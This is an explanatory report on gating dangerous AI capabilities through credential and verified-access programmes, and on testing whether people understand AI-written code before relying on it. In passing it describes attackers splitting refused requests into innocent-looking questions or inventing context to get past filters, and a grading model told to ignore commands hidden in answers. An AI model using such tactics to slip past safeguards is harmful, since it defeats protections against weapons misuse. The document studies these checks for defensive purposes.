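The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes a 2026 report in which Anthropic said that its older models could not meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, but that its newer ones could. The company also said it had stopped several scientists whose work might have contributed to biological weapons. One was preparing a grant application for research on altering a mosquito-borne virus, and Anthropic found signs that the work was meant for a military research body.

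Anthropic acknowledged that it could not always tell weapons work from legitimate medical research such as vaccine development, and it blocked the activity without waiting to be certain. An exam would not have resolved this doubt, since a scientist with either purpose would have passed. The useful evidence was whom the scientist worked for, and Anthropic said the people in these cases had tried to hide their purpose.

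### Asking for credentials

Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same question about how antibodies recognise a virus might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. A filter that checks only the conversation can't reliably tell them apart, and a liar can invent a reassuring context. An attacker can also split a request that the system would refuse into a series of questions that each look innocent. Wybitul wants AI companies to obtain information from outside the conversation, where it is harder to fake.

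In Wybitul's scheme, a company and its expert advisers would first sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk. They would break a hazardous project into parts and consider how often people need each part for harmless purposes. In his example from biology, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, some laboratory methods are moderate-risk, and detailed knowledge of viral surface proteins is high-risk.

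The company would then decide what credentials each category requires. For moderate risks it might check the user's identity, which Wybitul estimates would cost less than two dollars per person. The check would discourage some attackers and help investigators trace the others afterwards. For high risks the company would ask for an existing professional certificate, such as one issued by a government for handling dangerous pathogens.

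As the model writes its answer, a classifier would check whether the text belongs to a restricted category and whether the user has the right credentials. If the text is restricted and the user lacks the credentials, the system could refuse and say which credential the answer requires. If the classifier is unsure, the system could let the model finish but log the exchange and send the answer for a safety review before the user sees it.

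Wybitul estimates that even a crude version covering every question about pathogens would inconvenience people in only 0.85% of conversations. But he has not built the system, and he acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may not divide neatly into harmless and harmful parts. Researchers in countries without the right certificates could also lose access. Hendrycks and colleagues list checking customers' information as a problem with no clean technical solution.

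A biosafety certificate offers more protection against misuse than an exam set by an AI company could. Its holder has usually trained in a real laboratory, where other people saw how they worked, and this provides some of the protection that Amodei attributes to a scientific career. But the certificate only shows that its holder can handle dangerous material responsibly, and the Ivins case illustrates that such a person may still choose not to.

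### What AI companies check

The largest AI companies now run verified-access programmes that resemble Wybitul's scheme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that both companies have converged on selective access for their most capable cybersecurity models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives the clearest example, in which the company sells one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which has safeguards designed to allow cybersecurity and life sciences work, is available only through trusted-access programmes.

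The conditions for the cybersecurity programme appear in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, description of the work, account security |
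| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The above, plus staff background checks and evidence of a genuine testing business or team |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Stricter security and an in-depth review with the US government |

What the model will do depends heavily on the access tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a trial in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations five times each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, four attempts succeeded. With Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34.

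Anthropic does not give applicants its own exam in any tier. The closest equivalent is in Red Team Access, where an in-house team can support its application with its members' offensive security certificates, some of which require a practical exam. The team can instead submit published research or a redacted test report. Certificates are required only for small testing firms that lack other proof of their standing, and each of these firms needs just two certified testers. Anthropic advises companies to give this tier only to security specialists, but the company's administrator decides who gets it. A new employee with no certificate could therefore receive access that a self-taught expert working alone could not.

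OpenAI's checks for biology also focus on the institution. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. The company considers their biosafety and security controls and their intended work, and still blocks help with weapons. It doesn't mention testing what individual researchers know. In May 2026, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised biology model, to vetted developers and US government partners working on defence against biological threats.

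Google DeepMind also vets users for advanced capabilities, The Irish Times reports, and like the other two companies, it monitors account activity. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the company also plans to offer trusted access to its models through its work with a new British government laboratory for AI and biosecurity.

For a time in June 2026, the US government itself decided who could use some AI models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had taken two models offline to comply with an order that barred foreign nationals from using them. A person's nationality reveals even less about what they understand than their employer does. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government approval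 to become the long-term default.

These programmes therefore look mainly at who people are, whom they work for and what they say they will do. This makes sense for preventing misuse, because an employer can notice odd behaviour and has something to lose. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse afterwards. The checks are weakest against insiders, who Chan and colleagues warn can get around verification, authorisation and monitoring. A malicious employee of an approved laboratory would pass most of them without lying. Companies that check only identity and employer also don't learn whether an honest user is competent, so they do little to prevent accidents.

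### Could preparing for the test spread the danger?

An exam meant to keep hazardous knowledge about pathogens from novices could help them acquire it. The exam would need a syllabus, which would tell them what to study, and those who failed would learn which gaps to fill before their next attempt.

Examiners could limit what the test teaches attackers by concentrating on safety. They could ask how an experiment might escape control, what early signs of trouble to look for and when to stop, without asking how to make anything more harmful. They could also question applicants about their proposed work, so that there is no general list of topics to publish. Learning exactly why a step is dangerous still teaches someone something about causing harm. But universities already teach most of this material, and an attacker would gain little from knowing when to shut an experiment down.

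An exam that avoids hazardous knowledge would be easier for a malicious novice to pass. They could study containment rules for a few weeks, perhaps with an AI tutor, and then ask for the help they wanted. To exclude such people, examiners would have to test for the advanced knowledge they were trying not to spread.

Hong's results make the choice harder. If manual skill is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, a published syllabus does little damage, but a written exam doesn't test for that skill. If the main obstacle is written knowledge, the exam is a relevant test, but its syllabus helps people acquire that knowledge. Practical training in a supervised laboratory would avoid this problem, because the teachers can decide whom to admit and watch how each person works. It would also take months or years, and much of the protection Joy and Amodei had in mind came from that delay.

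## How can understanding be tested?

A written exam shows little about how someone works at a laboratory bench, and every other kind of test also misses some abilities. An organisation choosing a test needs to know which abilities each kind reveals and how a candidate could pass without them. In the hospital, an examiner could ask the engineer about the AI agent's permission change in at least six ways.

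| Format | Sample question | Easiest way to pass without understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | A pharmacist opens the record of a patient on her ward. What can she see? (a) The medication chart. (b) The chart and the nursing notes. (c) Everything a nurse can see. (d) Nothing until a nurse approves. | Guess, or get the answers from a colleague |
| Written explanation | How does the system decide whether a pharmacist may open a chart, and what stops her from opening the psychiatric notes? | Have an AI write it, or restate the code in English |
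| Predicting the effect of a change | The nightly update from the staff roster fails, so every pharmacist's ward field is blank. What can pharmacists open in the morning? | Run the code, or ask an AI that can |
| Finding a planted fault | This copy of the code contains some faults. Mark each one and describe the harm it could do. | Compare it with the original, or mark everything that looks odd |
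| Rebuilding the reasoning unaided | A pharmacist has read notes she should not have seen. Without the code or the agent's summary, draw the steps from logging in to opening a record, and mark where the extra permission could have come in. | Memorise a diagram |
| Oral examination | You said the rule checks the ward. Is that the pharmacist's ward or the patient's? What happens while a patient is moving between wards? | Talk well, or read answers from a hidden screen |

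### What each format shows

Multiple-choice questions are quick to mark and can cover a lot of a system in ten minutes. They can also test more than memory. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) describes an experiment that used them to test whether programmers could summarise a piece of code, run it in their heads, see how it was organised and maintain it. The code stayed on the screen, but participants had only two to three minutes for four questions, which gave them little time to read it from scratch.

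Guessing is harder to prevent. On a four-question test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing has about a 5% chance of getting at least three right. The experiment in *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) deducted points for wrong selections, which makes guessing less attractive.

Examiners also have to write questions about code that has only just been written. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, used an AI model to do this. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code, and half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The model then wrote questions about each student's own program, such as which functions it contained, what a certain part was for, and what would happen if that part changed. Students with the agent built the game faster and more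 accurately, but scored much lower on the questions.

The wording of such questions can give away the answers. To check for this, Balepur and colleagues had two students answer 12 of them without seeing the code. They got 38% right, when guessing would have got about 50%. The check was very small, but a hospital could easily copy it. If engineers who have never seen the permission change can pass a test on it, the test isn't measuring whether they understand the change.

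The agent users did worse on every type of question except those about the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues showed students the part of the code that would change, so general knowledge of web pages may have been enough to answer those questions. The sample question about the blank ward field is harder to answer from general knowledge, because the engineer has to know that the permission code depends on the roster. A major practical advantage of prediction questions is that the examiner can make the change on a test copy of the system and see whether the engineer was right.

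A planted fault tests the skill a reviewer needs most, but it also tests general skill at reading code. Oertel and colleagues found that people caught 88.5% of the planted faults in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a chatbot, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. A good programmer could therefore do fairly well on a change they knew nothing about. False alarms distinguished the unfamiliar code more clearly, with about 13% of the marks people made on it being wrong, compared with about 3% on the other two programs. An examiner should therefore count wrong marks as well as missed faults. The researchers also varied the number of faults so that participants couldn't stop once they had found the expected number.

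Their faults were small alterations, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. The fault in the hospital might be a check that nobody wrote, and something missing is harder to notice than something wrong.

Rebuilding the reasoning comes closest to what the engineer would have to do after a leak. It is slow to mark because two correct diagrams may look different. An examiner can make memorising less useful by changing the incident, for example by asking about a receptionist who can suddenly change prescriptions.

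Asking someone to extend the code is another practical test, but the quality of the existing code affects the result. In a second task, Balepur and colleagues had students add features to their own games without the agent. Students who had built their games with the agent did no worse than the others, apparently because they started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for how well each student's first version worked, the agent users did worse. A fair version of this test would give everyone the same code to extend.

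An oral examiner can follow up a vague answer until the candidate makes it precise or gets stuck. Universities have long used oral exams for doctoral theses. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) acknowledges that these exams can reveal whether the work is the student's own and whether the student understands the subject, but calls them slow, subjective, and hard to audit without a full transcript. Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos of New York University are more optimistic in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026). They argue that examiners become more consistent when they share a marking scheme, and that universities gave up oral exams mainly because of the cost.

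For a single change, a prediction question and a few minutes of live follow-up would probably reveal more than a long written test. Multiple-choice questions are better for checking whether someone knows the permission system in general.

### Why people cannot certify themselves

People often overrate their own understanding, so asking engineers whether they understand the change can mislead, though it is much easier than testing them. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate their understanding of devices such as a cylinder lock, explain some of them step by step, and then rate themselves again. Their ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

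The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plot of a film or how to bake biscuits. People's ratings did not fall in the same way after they described these. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that when people can see a device's parts, they mistake what they could work out by looking at it for what they already know. An engineer with the agent's code on the screen could easily make the same mistake. They also know how to get the agent to make a change, and may mistake that for understanding the change itself.

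Self-ratings still contain some information. In Oertel's experiment, people who rated their understanding one point higher on a five-point scale took about 20% less time to find each fault. However, 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings scored the code they had written and the code they had produced with the chatbot the same, and the typical rating for both was the maximum. Balepur's agent users also recognised that they understood their code less well. An engineer who wants to release a change before the weekend has a reason to give a high rating, which none of these people had.

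### A test for the person who decides

A hospital director who decides whether agents may edit the permission code at all has to understand much more than the engineer, who has to understand one change. The director will probably rely on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI can help produce a coherent safety case that nobody involved understands. In August 2026 they proposed a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make a particular decision and gives evidence for the claim.

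The statement covers four things.

| What the person must understand | In the hospital | One of the tests Barrett and colleagues devised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The safety justification | Why the evidence supports letting agents edit the code | Find an error that an expert has planted in the safety case |
| The system in its context | How the agent, reviewers, roster and wards affect one another | Explain it to a colleague without notes, then take 15 minutes of questions |
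| The decision | What the hospital gains, and what follows if the choice is wrong | Imagine that the decision has proved unsafe six months later, and say what you misjudged |
| The framing of the decision | Why the hospital is considering agents and not, say, another engineer | Say how your decision would change if its scope were broader or narrower |

For each of these, the decision-maker must show that they can reason from the evidence to the conclusion, explain the matter in their own words, predict what a change would do, challenge weak points, and say how to revise the argument if part of it failed. The framing is especially important because they could do well on everything else and still have answered the wrong question.

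Barrett and colleagues tried to write such statements for an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people and whose managers want to use an AI coding agent. They devised 33 tests, many with a standard for passing. In one, an expert secretly prepares six changes to the system, and the decision-maker must predict the effects of at least five, either correctly or with good reasons. The decision-maker fails the 15 minutes of questioning if they fall back on "The case says so".

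The statement also lists what the person does not understand and whether the decision depends on each gap. In the robotics example, the decision-maker did not need to know the AI model's internal design because the controls had to work with any design. Another team member admitted not knowing where the one-in-10,000 probability in the main safety claim came from, and the decision did depend on that. Someone with a gap that affects the decision must close it, justify trusting another person's understanding, or not make the decision.

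The list depends on the director's honesty, and a director who wants the project to go ahead has a reason to call every gap unimportant. The marking has a similar weakness, because Barrett and colleagues would leave some tests to the decision-maker's own judgement and others to a consensus of the project group, who may want the same outcome. An outside examiner would be better for both.

Nobody will know whether the tests distinguish people who understand from people who don't until real decision-makers take them. The only practical evidence is that writing the statements made team members notice gaps in their own understanding, even though they had worked on the safety analysis. The method has more than thirty tests, so it suits decisions that an organisation makes a few times a year, but it would be far too slow for an engineer who approves several changes a day.

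### What a pass is worth

A test is valid if it measures what the organisation wants to know. The hospital wants to know whether people who pass are better at stopping bad permission changes and at dealing with the ones that get through. None of the experiments with programmers followed participants back to their jobs to check this. In Balepur's study, students who had done better on an earlier web programming quiz also tended to score higher, so the questions were measuring something real, but part of each score reflected general skill rather than knowledge of the particular program.

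A test is reliable if the same person would get much the same result with another set of questions or another examiner. Reliability alone is not enough, since a spelling test can rank engineers consistently without showing who understands permissions. But an unreliable test cannot be very valid, because its results depend too much on luck. Asking more questions and giving examiners a common marking scheme usually make a test more reliable.

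The organisation must then choose a pass mark. In a common method named after the psychologist William Angoff, experts imagine a candidate who understands just enough, and estimate how likely that person is to answer each question correctly. They add up the estimates to get the pass mark. The experts must know how much understanding is just enough, and nobody has measured that for supervising AI-written code.

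Wherever the pass mark is set, some people will get the wrong result. A false pass goes to someone who does not understand, and a false fail goes to someone who does. Suppose 1,000 engineers take a test, and 700 of them understand the permission system. The test passes 90% of those who understand it and 30% of those who do not.

Of the 700 people who understand the system, 630 pass and 70 fail. Of the 300 who do not, 90 pass and 210 fail. So 90 of the 720 people who receive a certificate (12.5%) do not understand the system, and 70 of the 280 who fail (25%) do understand it.

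Now suppose candidates can secretly use AI, and the test passes 80% of those who do not understand the system. Then 240 of the 870 people who pass, or about 28%, do not understand it. If the hospital had approved everyone without a test, the figure would have been 30%, so the test is now almost useless as a filter. It is also unfair, because 70 of the 130 people who fail, more than half, do understand the system.

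The rules for retakes also matter. The last two rows of this table assume that luck on one attempt is independent of luck on another, and that nobody learns anything between attempts.

| Rule | People who pass but do not understand | People who fail but do understand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One test, no AI help | 12.5% of passes | 25% of fails |
| One test, AI help for those who need it | 28% of passes | 54% of fails |
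| Three attempts, one pass is enough | 22% of passes | Under 1% of fails |
| Three different tests, all must be passed | 1.6% of passes | 39% of fails |

Real results would be less extreme, because someone who bluffs well in one test will probably bluff well in the next. Generous retakes still protect people who had a bad day and let more bluffers through, while requiring several passes does the opposite. The hospital can tolerate many false fails if a colleague can take over the change. If only two people can repair the system at night, failing one of them by mistake is itself dangerous.

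An organisation can also trust a pass less when fewer of the people taking the test understand the system. If only 300 of the 1,000 engineers understood it, the same test without AI help would give 270 correct passes and 210 false ones, so almost 44% of the passes would be false.

### Keeping AI out of the answers

The 80% in this example is invented, but it is plausible for a test that people take alone at a computer. In 2024 Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading reported that they had submitted AI-written answers to take-home psychology exams under the names of invented students. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to detect 94% of the AI-written submissions and on average gave AI-written work higher grades than real students' work.

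Remote supervision catches some cheating. In the Explanation Gate experiment (*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*), the group without AI worked on computers that flagged any long text pasted from elsewhere, and the researcher checked a random tenth of the screen recordings. Neither measure would detect someone typing out an answer from a phone. Balepur and colleagues thought a ban on AI would be too hard to enforce, so they gave their comparison group a restricted chatbot instead.

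Live questions make prepared text less useful because the next question depends on the last answer. But since 2025 companies have sold software that listens to a video call and shows the candidate suggested replies, so questioning someone over video tests their unaided understanding only if the examiner can also see the room and the screen. Sitting at the same desk is simpler. In the hospital, a colleague could do this in five minutes, but a company whose staff work from home on three continents would have to arrange supervised test centres or accept more false passes.

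An unaided check can still let the engineer look things up. Lin and colleagues argue that what matters is whether a person can still reason when assistance is missing, late or in dispute, and that this need not mean banning tools. The hospital could let the engineer search the code and read the access logs, as they would after a real leak, but turn off the agent that could interpret the code and logs.

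### When AI asks the questions and marks the answers

AI has also made oral examinations much cheaper. Ipeirotis and Rizakos built an automated one for a business course at NYU. Fortune (2026) reports that students log in from home when it suits them, and the system asks about their group project in a voice cloned from a professor's, then follows up on their answers. If a student gets stuck, it gives clues. According to WSN (2026), the university's student newspaper, the system gave 36 exams of 25 minutes each over nine days, and models from three companies then graded the transcripts. NYU Stern, the business school, says grading costs less than a dollar per exam.

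Some features of the system would improve human examinations too. It keeps a transcript of every session, so a candidate can challenge a grade, and it fixes each person's topics before the call starts. Hints are harder to handle, because two students may reach the same answer even though one needed three hints. After a leak, an engineer will have to work without any.

Ipeirotis told WSN that the AI grades were "more consistent" than his own. NYU Stern adds that different models' grades moved closer together after the models considered one another's assessments. Both points concern reliability, but the three models may agree because they all give fluent answers higher grades. Sharing assessments would then increase agreement without making the grade more accurate.

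AI graders do best when the marking scheme leaves little to judge. Balepur and colleagues used a model to check students' programs against 15 specific rules, such as whether the page was centred. On a sample of 20 programs, it agreed almost perfectly with one of the researchers (0.96 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). It's much harder to decide whether an explanation shows cause-and-effect reasoning, which was the standard for passing the Explanation Gate. The gate's designer sensibly chose a grader from a different company than the model that wrote the code, because models tend to favour their own style, and told it to ignore any commands hidden in the answer, such as a request for full marks.

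Before a hospital relies on such a grader, experts should mark a sample of the answers it has graded, without seeing its grades. The sample should include polished answers that are wrong and clumsy answers that are right, because these would show whether fluent writing raises the grades.

### Fairness to candidates

Human examiners can have the same preference, and it most harms people taking the test in a second language. An engineer who would find the faulty permission in a minute may need several minutes to describe it in English. Oral exams can also disadvantage people who are deaf, who stammer, or who become very anxious under questioning. Strict time limits are hard on people with dyslexia, and a drawing task may be impossible for someone who is blind.

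American disability rules require the results of professional licensing exams to reflect the ability being tested, not the candidate's impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, unless the exam is meant to test those skills. To follow this principle, the hospital would have to decide which skills the job needs. If the engineer must explain a leak over the phone to the doctor on duty, some spoken communication is part of the job. If they only review code, they could type their answers, point to lines on the screen or have extra time. They can do all of this in a supervised room, so a different format need not make cheating easier.

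Automated tests can be unfair in new ways. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition systems from five large companies and found an average of 35 errors per 100 words for Black Americans, compared with 19 for white Americans. Today's systems are better, but a model that grades a transcript still cannot distinguish a recognition error from a candidate's mistake. Written answers can be checked with software meant to detect AI-written text, but Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven such detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers.

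An organisation can look for these effects by comparing pass rates between groups, then checking whether people who failed the oral test can find the same faults in writing. If a gap between groups disappears when the format changes, it probably has little to do with understanding.

### How long a pass should last

People soon forget some of what a test measures. In Oertel's experiment, participants said they had found 59% of the faults they caught in their own code by remembering the original lines. They took the test in the same session, and would presumably have remembered much less a few months later. A 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people who had not used a skill for more than a year performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of their training. Mental skills faded more than physical ones.

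Lin and colleagues want people retested from time to time but do not say how often. The hospital could find out by retesting a few engineers after three months, a few more after six, and the rest after a year. If many more people fail at six months than at three, certificates should expire before six months.

An engineer's knowledge can also go out of date even if they forget nothing. In the safety case that Barrett and colleagues drafted for the robotics company, whenever someone updates the coding agent's model, tools or permissions, the agent can't add code until it passes its checks again. The hospital could apply the same rule to people. An engineer who passed in March would take a short new test in May if the hospital had replaced its staff roster, because the old answer about the blank ward field might now be wrong.

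## Does having to explain AI's work before using it help?

A test can teach people as well as measure what they know. If engineers have to explain an AI agent's code before using it, they may read it more carefully and remember more of it when something breaks. The most direct study of this so far is the Explanation Gate experiment, which Sreecharan Sankaranarayanan, of the American company Extuitive, describes in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*.

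Sankaranarayanan recruited 78 novices in the United States, made up of 53 students of computing and related subjects and 25 recent graduates of coding boot camps. They could write a loop in JavaScript but had never worked professionally with React, the toolkit they had to use. Each had up to 90 minutes to build an app for enrolling students in courses. Twenty-six worked without AI, 26 used AI freely, and 26 used the same AI with the gate.

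### How the gate works

Both AI groups worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For the gated group, an add-on treated any code that appeared all at once as the AI's work if it was at least two lines or 50 characters long. The add-on then blocked the editor with a window that prompted the participant to explain the code's "causal logic" and how it handled state updates, which are changes to the information a program keeps track of. If someone tried to get around the window by editing or saving the file directly, the add-on reversed the change.

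A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored the explanation from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more unlocked the code. After a lower score, the code stayed locked and the participant saw two or three questions that hinted at what was missing. The participant then tried again.

The scores are based on the SOLO scale (Structure of Observed Learning Outcomes). The education researchers John Biggs and Kevin Collis devised it to grade answers by how well they connect ideas rather than how many facts they contain.

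| Score | What the answer does | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Restates the code or misses the point | Clicking the button adds the course to the list. | Fail |
| 2 | Names one relevant feature | It sends the course's ID to the database and then changes the screen. | Fail |
| 3 | Explains how the parts interact and why the code works | It waits for the server's reply because the course may be full, and shows the course only if the server accepts. | Pass |
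| 4 | Starts to consider unusual cases, bugs or limits | If the connection drops, the student may not know whether they are enrolled. | Pass |
| 5 | Also applies the idea elsewhere | Payments need the same check, since they can fail after the user clicks. | Pass |

The first two examples paraphrase answers in the paper, and the others are invented. The original scale also has a level for answers that list several relevant points without connecting them. The gate omits this level and splits the highest level in two.

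To score 3, a participant has to explain why the code works but doesn't have to explain how it might fail. The hospital engineer could pass by correctly explaining how the new rule compares the pharmacist's ward with the patient's, without noticing that the rule also opens the psychiatric notes. For the gate to catch this, the hospital would have to raise the pass mark to 4 or ask what else the change allows.

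### The repair task

After the building task, Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI, put a fault in the enrolment code and gave everyone 30 minutes to repair it. A correct version of the app waits for the server's reply and shows the course only if the enrolment succeeded. The faulty version showed the course immediately and did nothing if the server rejected the enrolment, so it appeared to work as long as every enrolment succeeded.

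| Group | Average score on the building task | Average building time | Repaired the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 65% | 88 minutes | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with the gate | 89% | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The two AI groups did about equally well on the building task, but 77% of the unrestricted group failed the repair, compared with 39% of the gated group. The gated group did almost as well as the people who had worked without AI. This comparison is less certain, because the paper confirms that everyone in the AI groups had built a working version of the enrolment feature but doesn't confirm this for the group without AI.

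The gate took up a median of 14.2 minutes per person. Participants met it six or seven times on average, for about two minutes each time, and needed an average of 2.4 attempts to get through. Most rejected answers (62%) only paraphrased the code or the request, according to the paper. That figure needs some caution, because the add-on reportedly recorded the length of each answer but not its text.

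If the gate made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the two AI groups would occur by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. The size of the benefit is much less certain because the experiment included so few people. The true gap in repair rates could plausibly be from about 14 to 63 percentage points. The paper also reports that the gate reduced "epistemic debt" by 41.7 points, but it gets this number by subtracting the share of people who repaired the fault from the average score on the building task. These measure different things, so the repair rates are a better guide.

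### Was it the explaining that helped?

Sankaranarayanan credits the gate with making people work out the logic of the code. It did several other things at the same time.

The group that had to explain the AI's code before using it spent about 36 minutes reading, writing or explaining code, compared with about 18 minutes for the unrestricted group. No group had to wait two minutes at each insertion without explaining anything, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of explaining from the effect of the extra time. According to the paper, the interruption itself may have contributed.

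The gate also tutored participants by responding to poor answers with questions that pointed towards better ones. An organisation that used a gate only to pass or fail people might therefore see less benefit.

A more serious problem is that the gate asked how the code handled state updates, and the fault that Sankaranarayanan planted later was in a state update. The gated group had therefore practised explaining the part of the program that later broke. Of those who repaired the fault, 64% said that the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. This is encouraging for an organisation that knows which failures it fears most, since it can ask about those, but it is little evidence that a gate would help with failures nobody thought to ask about.

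People may also study code more carefully because they expect questions. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments, each with 172 people, in which relying on an external aid made people do worse on a surprise memory test. The harm almost disappeared when people knew about the test beforehand, even though they still had to use the aid. Participants with the gate could also expect questions, since they knew after the first window that more would follow. If expecting questions produces much of the benefit, an organisation could ask at random and interrupt people far less often, but nobody has compared the two approaches with AI-written code.

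The experiment also measured only one supposed benefit of an understanding requirement, which is that people can better repair code that has gone wrong. It didn't test whether they were better at rejecting bad code in the first place, because the AI's enrolment code worked when participants accepted it and Sankaranarayanan broke it afterwards. The gated group's finished apps were no better than the unrestricted group's, so there is no sign that explaining helped people catch mistakes as they worked.

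All the participants were novices, and Sankaranarayanan warns that the gate might only be a burden for experienced programmers. Participants did the repair right after the building task, so the study did not test what they would remember a month later. The study also used old models. Today's agents can change dozens of files at once, and a short explanation could leave out most of the change, while a gate on every file would constantly interrupt people. Sankaranarayanan has released the software and study materials, but no other group seems to have published a replication yet.

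### An earlier trial with less encouraging results

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, had already tested something very similar to the gate. They compared seven ways of making students engage with AI-written code before using it. In one, the software highlighted parts of the code and asked three to five questions about them, and a model scored the answers. After a third failed attempt, the software showed the correct answer and let the student continue.

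The other techniques included typing out the code by hand, putting scrambled lines in order, finding planted errors, and stepping through the code while predicting variables' values at a few key points. The technique that looked most promising required students to say what the program should do next before they saw each line.

In the first trial, 82 students each either used one of seven techniques or had plain AI, which showed them the code and an explanation. They then wrote two similar programs without AI. Students who had plain AI scored 31.5 on average, and those who had worked out each step scored 58.3. None of the seven techniques did significantly better than plain AI, but each group had only ten or eleven people, and the researchers calculated that they would have needed 153 participants.

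The researchers then improved the two techniques they considered best and had 42 students try both, as well as plain AI. One technique now asked students to predict values and then explain what the code was for. On later unaided tasks, students scored 64.3 after predicting and explaining, 57.6 after plain AI, and 55.0 after working out each step. These differences could easily be due to chance, and working out each step had scored highest in the first trial. Predicting and explaining took about 21 minutes, compared with eight for plain AI.

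The one clear gain was that students who had worked out each step were better at judging how well they could code without AI. This could make someone more likely to ask for help, but the study did not test that.

These results do not necessarily contradict Sankaranarayanan's. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested whether students could use the same ideas in other programs, while Sankaranarayanan tested whether people could repair the program they had just explained. Explaining code may help people more with that code than with programming in general, which would be enough for the hospital. But the trials were so small that much of the difference could also be due to chance.

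One of the students who had to answer questions complained that the questions did not help with understanding "the code as a whole, just little bits of it". This complaint is relevant to any gate. The hospital engineer, for example, could explain every line of the agent's change and still not see how it combines with an older rule elsewhere.

### Waiting, or answering first

Other researchers have tried to stop people from accepting bad advice by interrupting their decisions instead of asking them to explain anything. They call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions and borrowed the idea from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and pauses during routine decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to work with AI, and most later research on the subject builds on its experiment.

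In an online experiment, researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and reasons immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

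When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its advice right away picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. People given one of the three interruptions picked it 27% of the time, and people with no AI picked it 49% of the time on the same questions. The interruptions undid less than half of the harm from the bad advice.

Overall accuracy was about the same with the interruptions (57%) as without them (56%). Since people did better when the advice was wrong, they probably did slightly worse when it was right. That trade would be worthwhile in a hospital, where wrongly approving a permission change does far more harm than wrongly questioning one, but not for low-stakes work such as renaming photographs.

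None of the three interruptions in this experiment required people to explain why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, although Kazemitabaar and colleagues describe the experiment as requiring this. The experiment also found no significant difference between the three, so a 30-second wait may have worked about as well as answering first. This makes it harder to assume that explaining is what helped in Sankaranarayanan's experiment.

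The benefit was also more even than summaries of the study suggest. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking improved by 21 percentage points at choosing which ingredient to remove, and the others improved by 17. Only those who enjoy hard thinking also became significantly better at finding the best replacement.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI tool. Some had to record their own findings before they saw the AI's. They were less likely than the others to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it, which makes people less likely to take good advice as well as bad.

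Requiring an explanation after the AI has answered might make people less likely to catch its mistakes. An engineer who has just argued that a change works has a reason to go on believing it. To avoid this, the hospital could ask the engineer, before the agent starts, to list what the change should and should not allow. The engineer could then compare the code with this list and notice that psychiatric notes were never on it.

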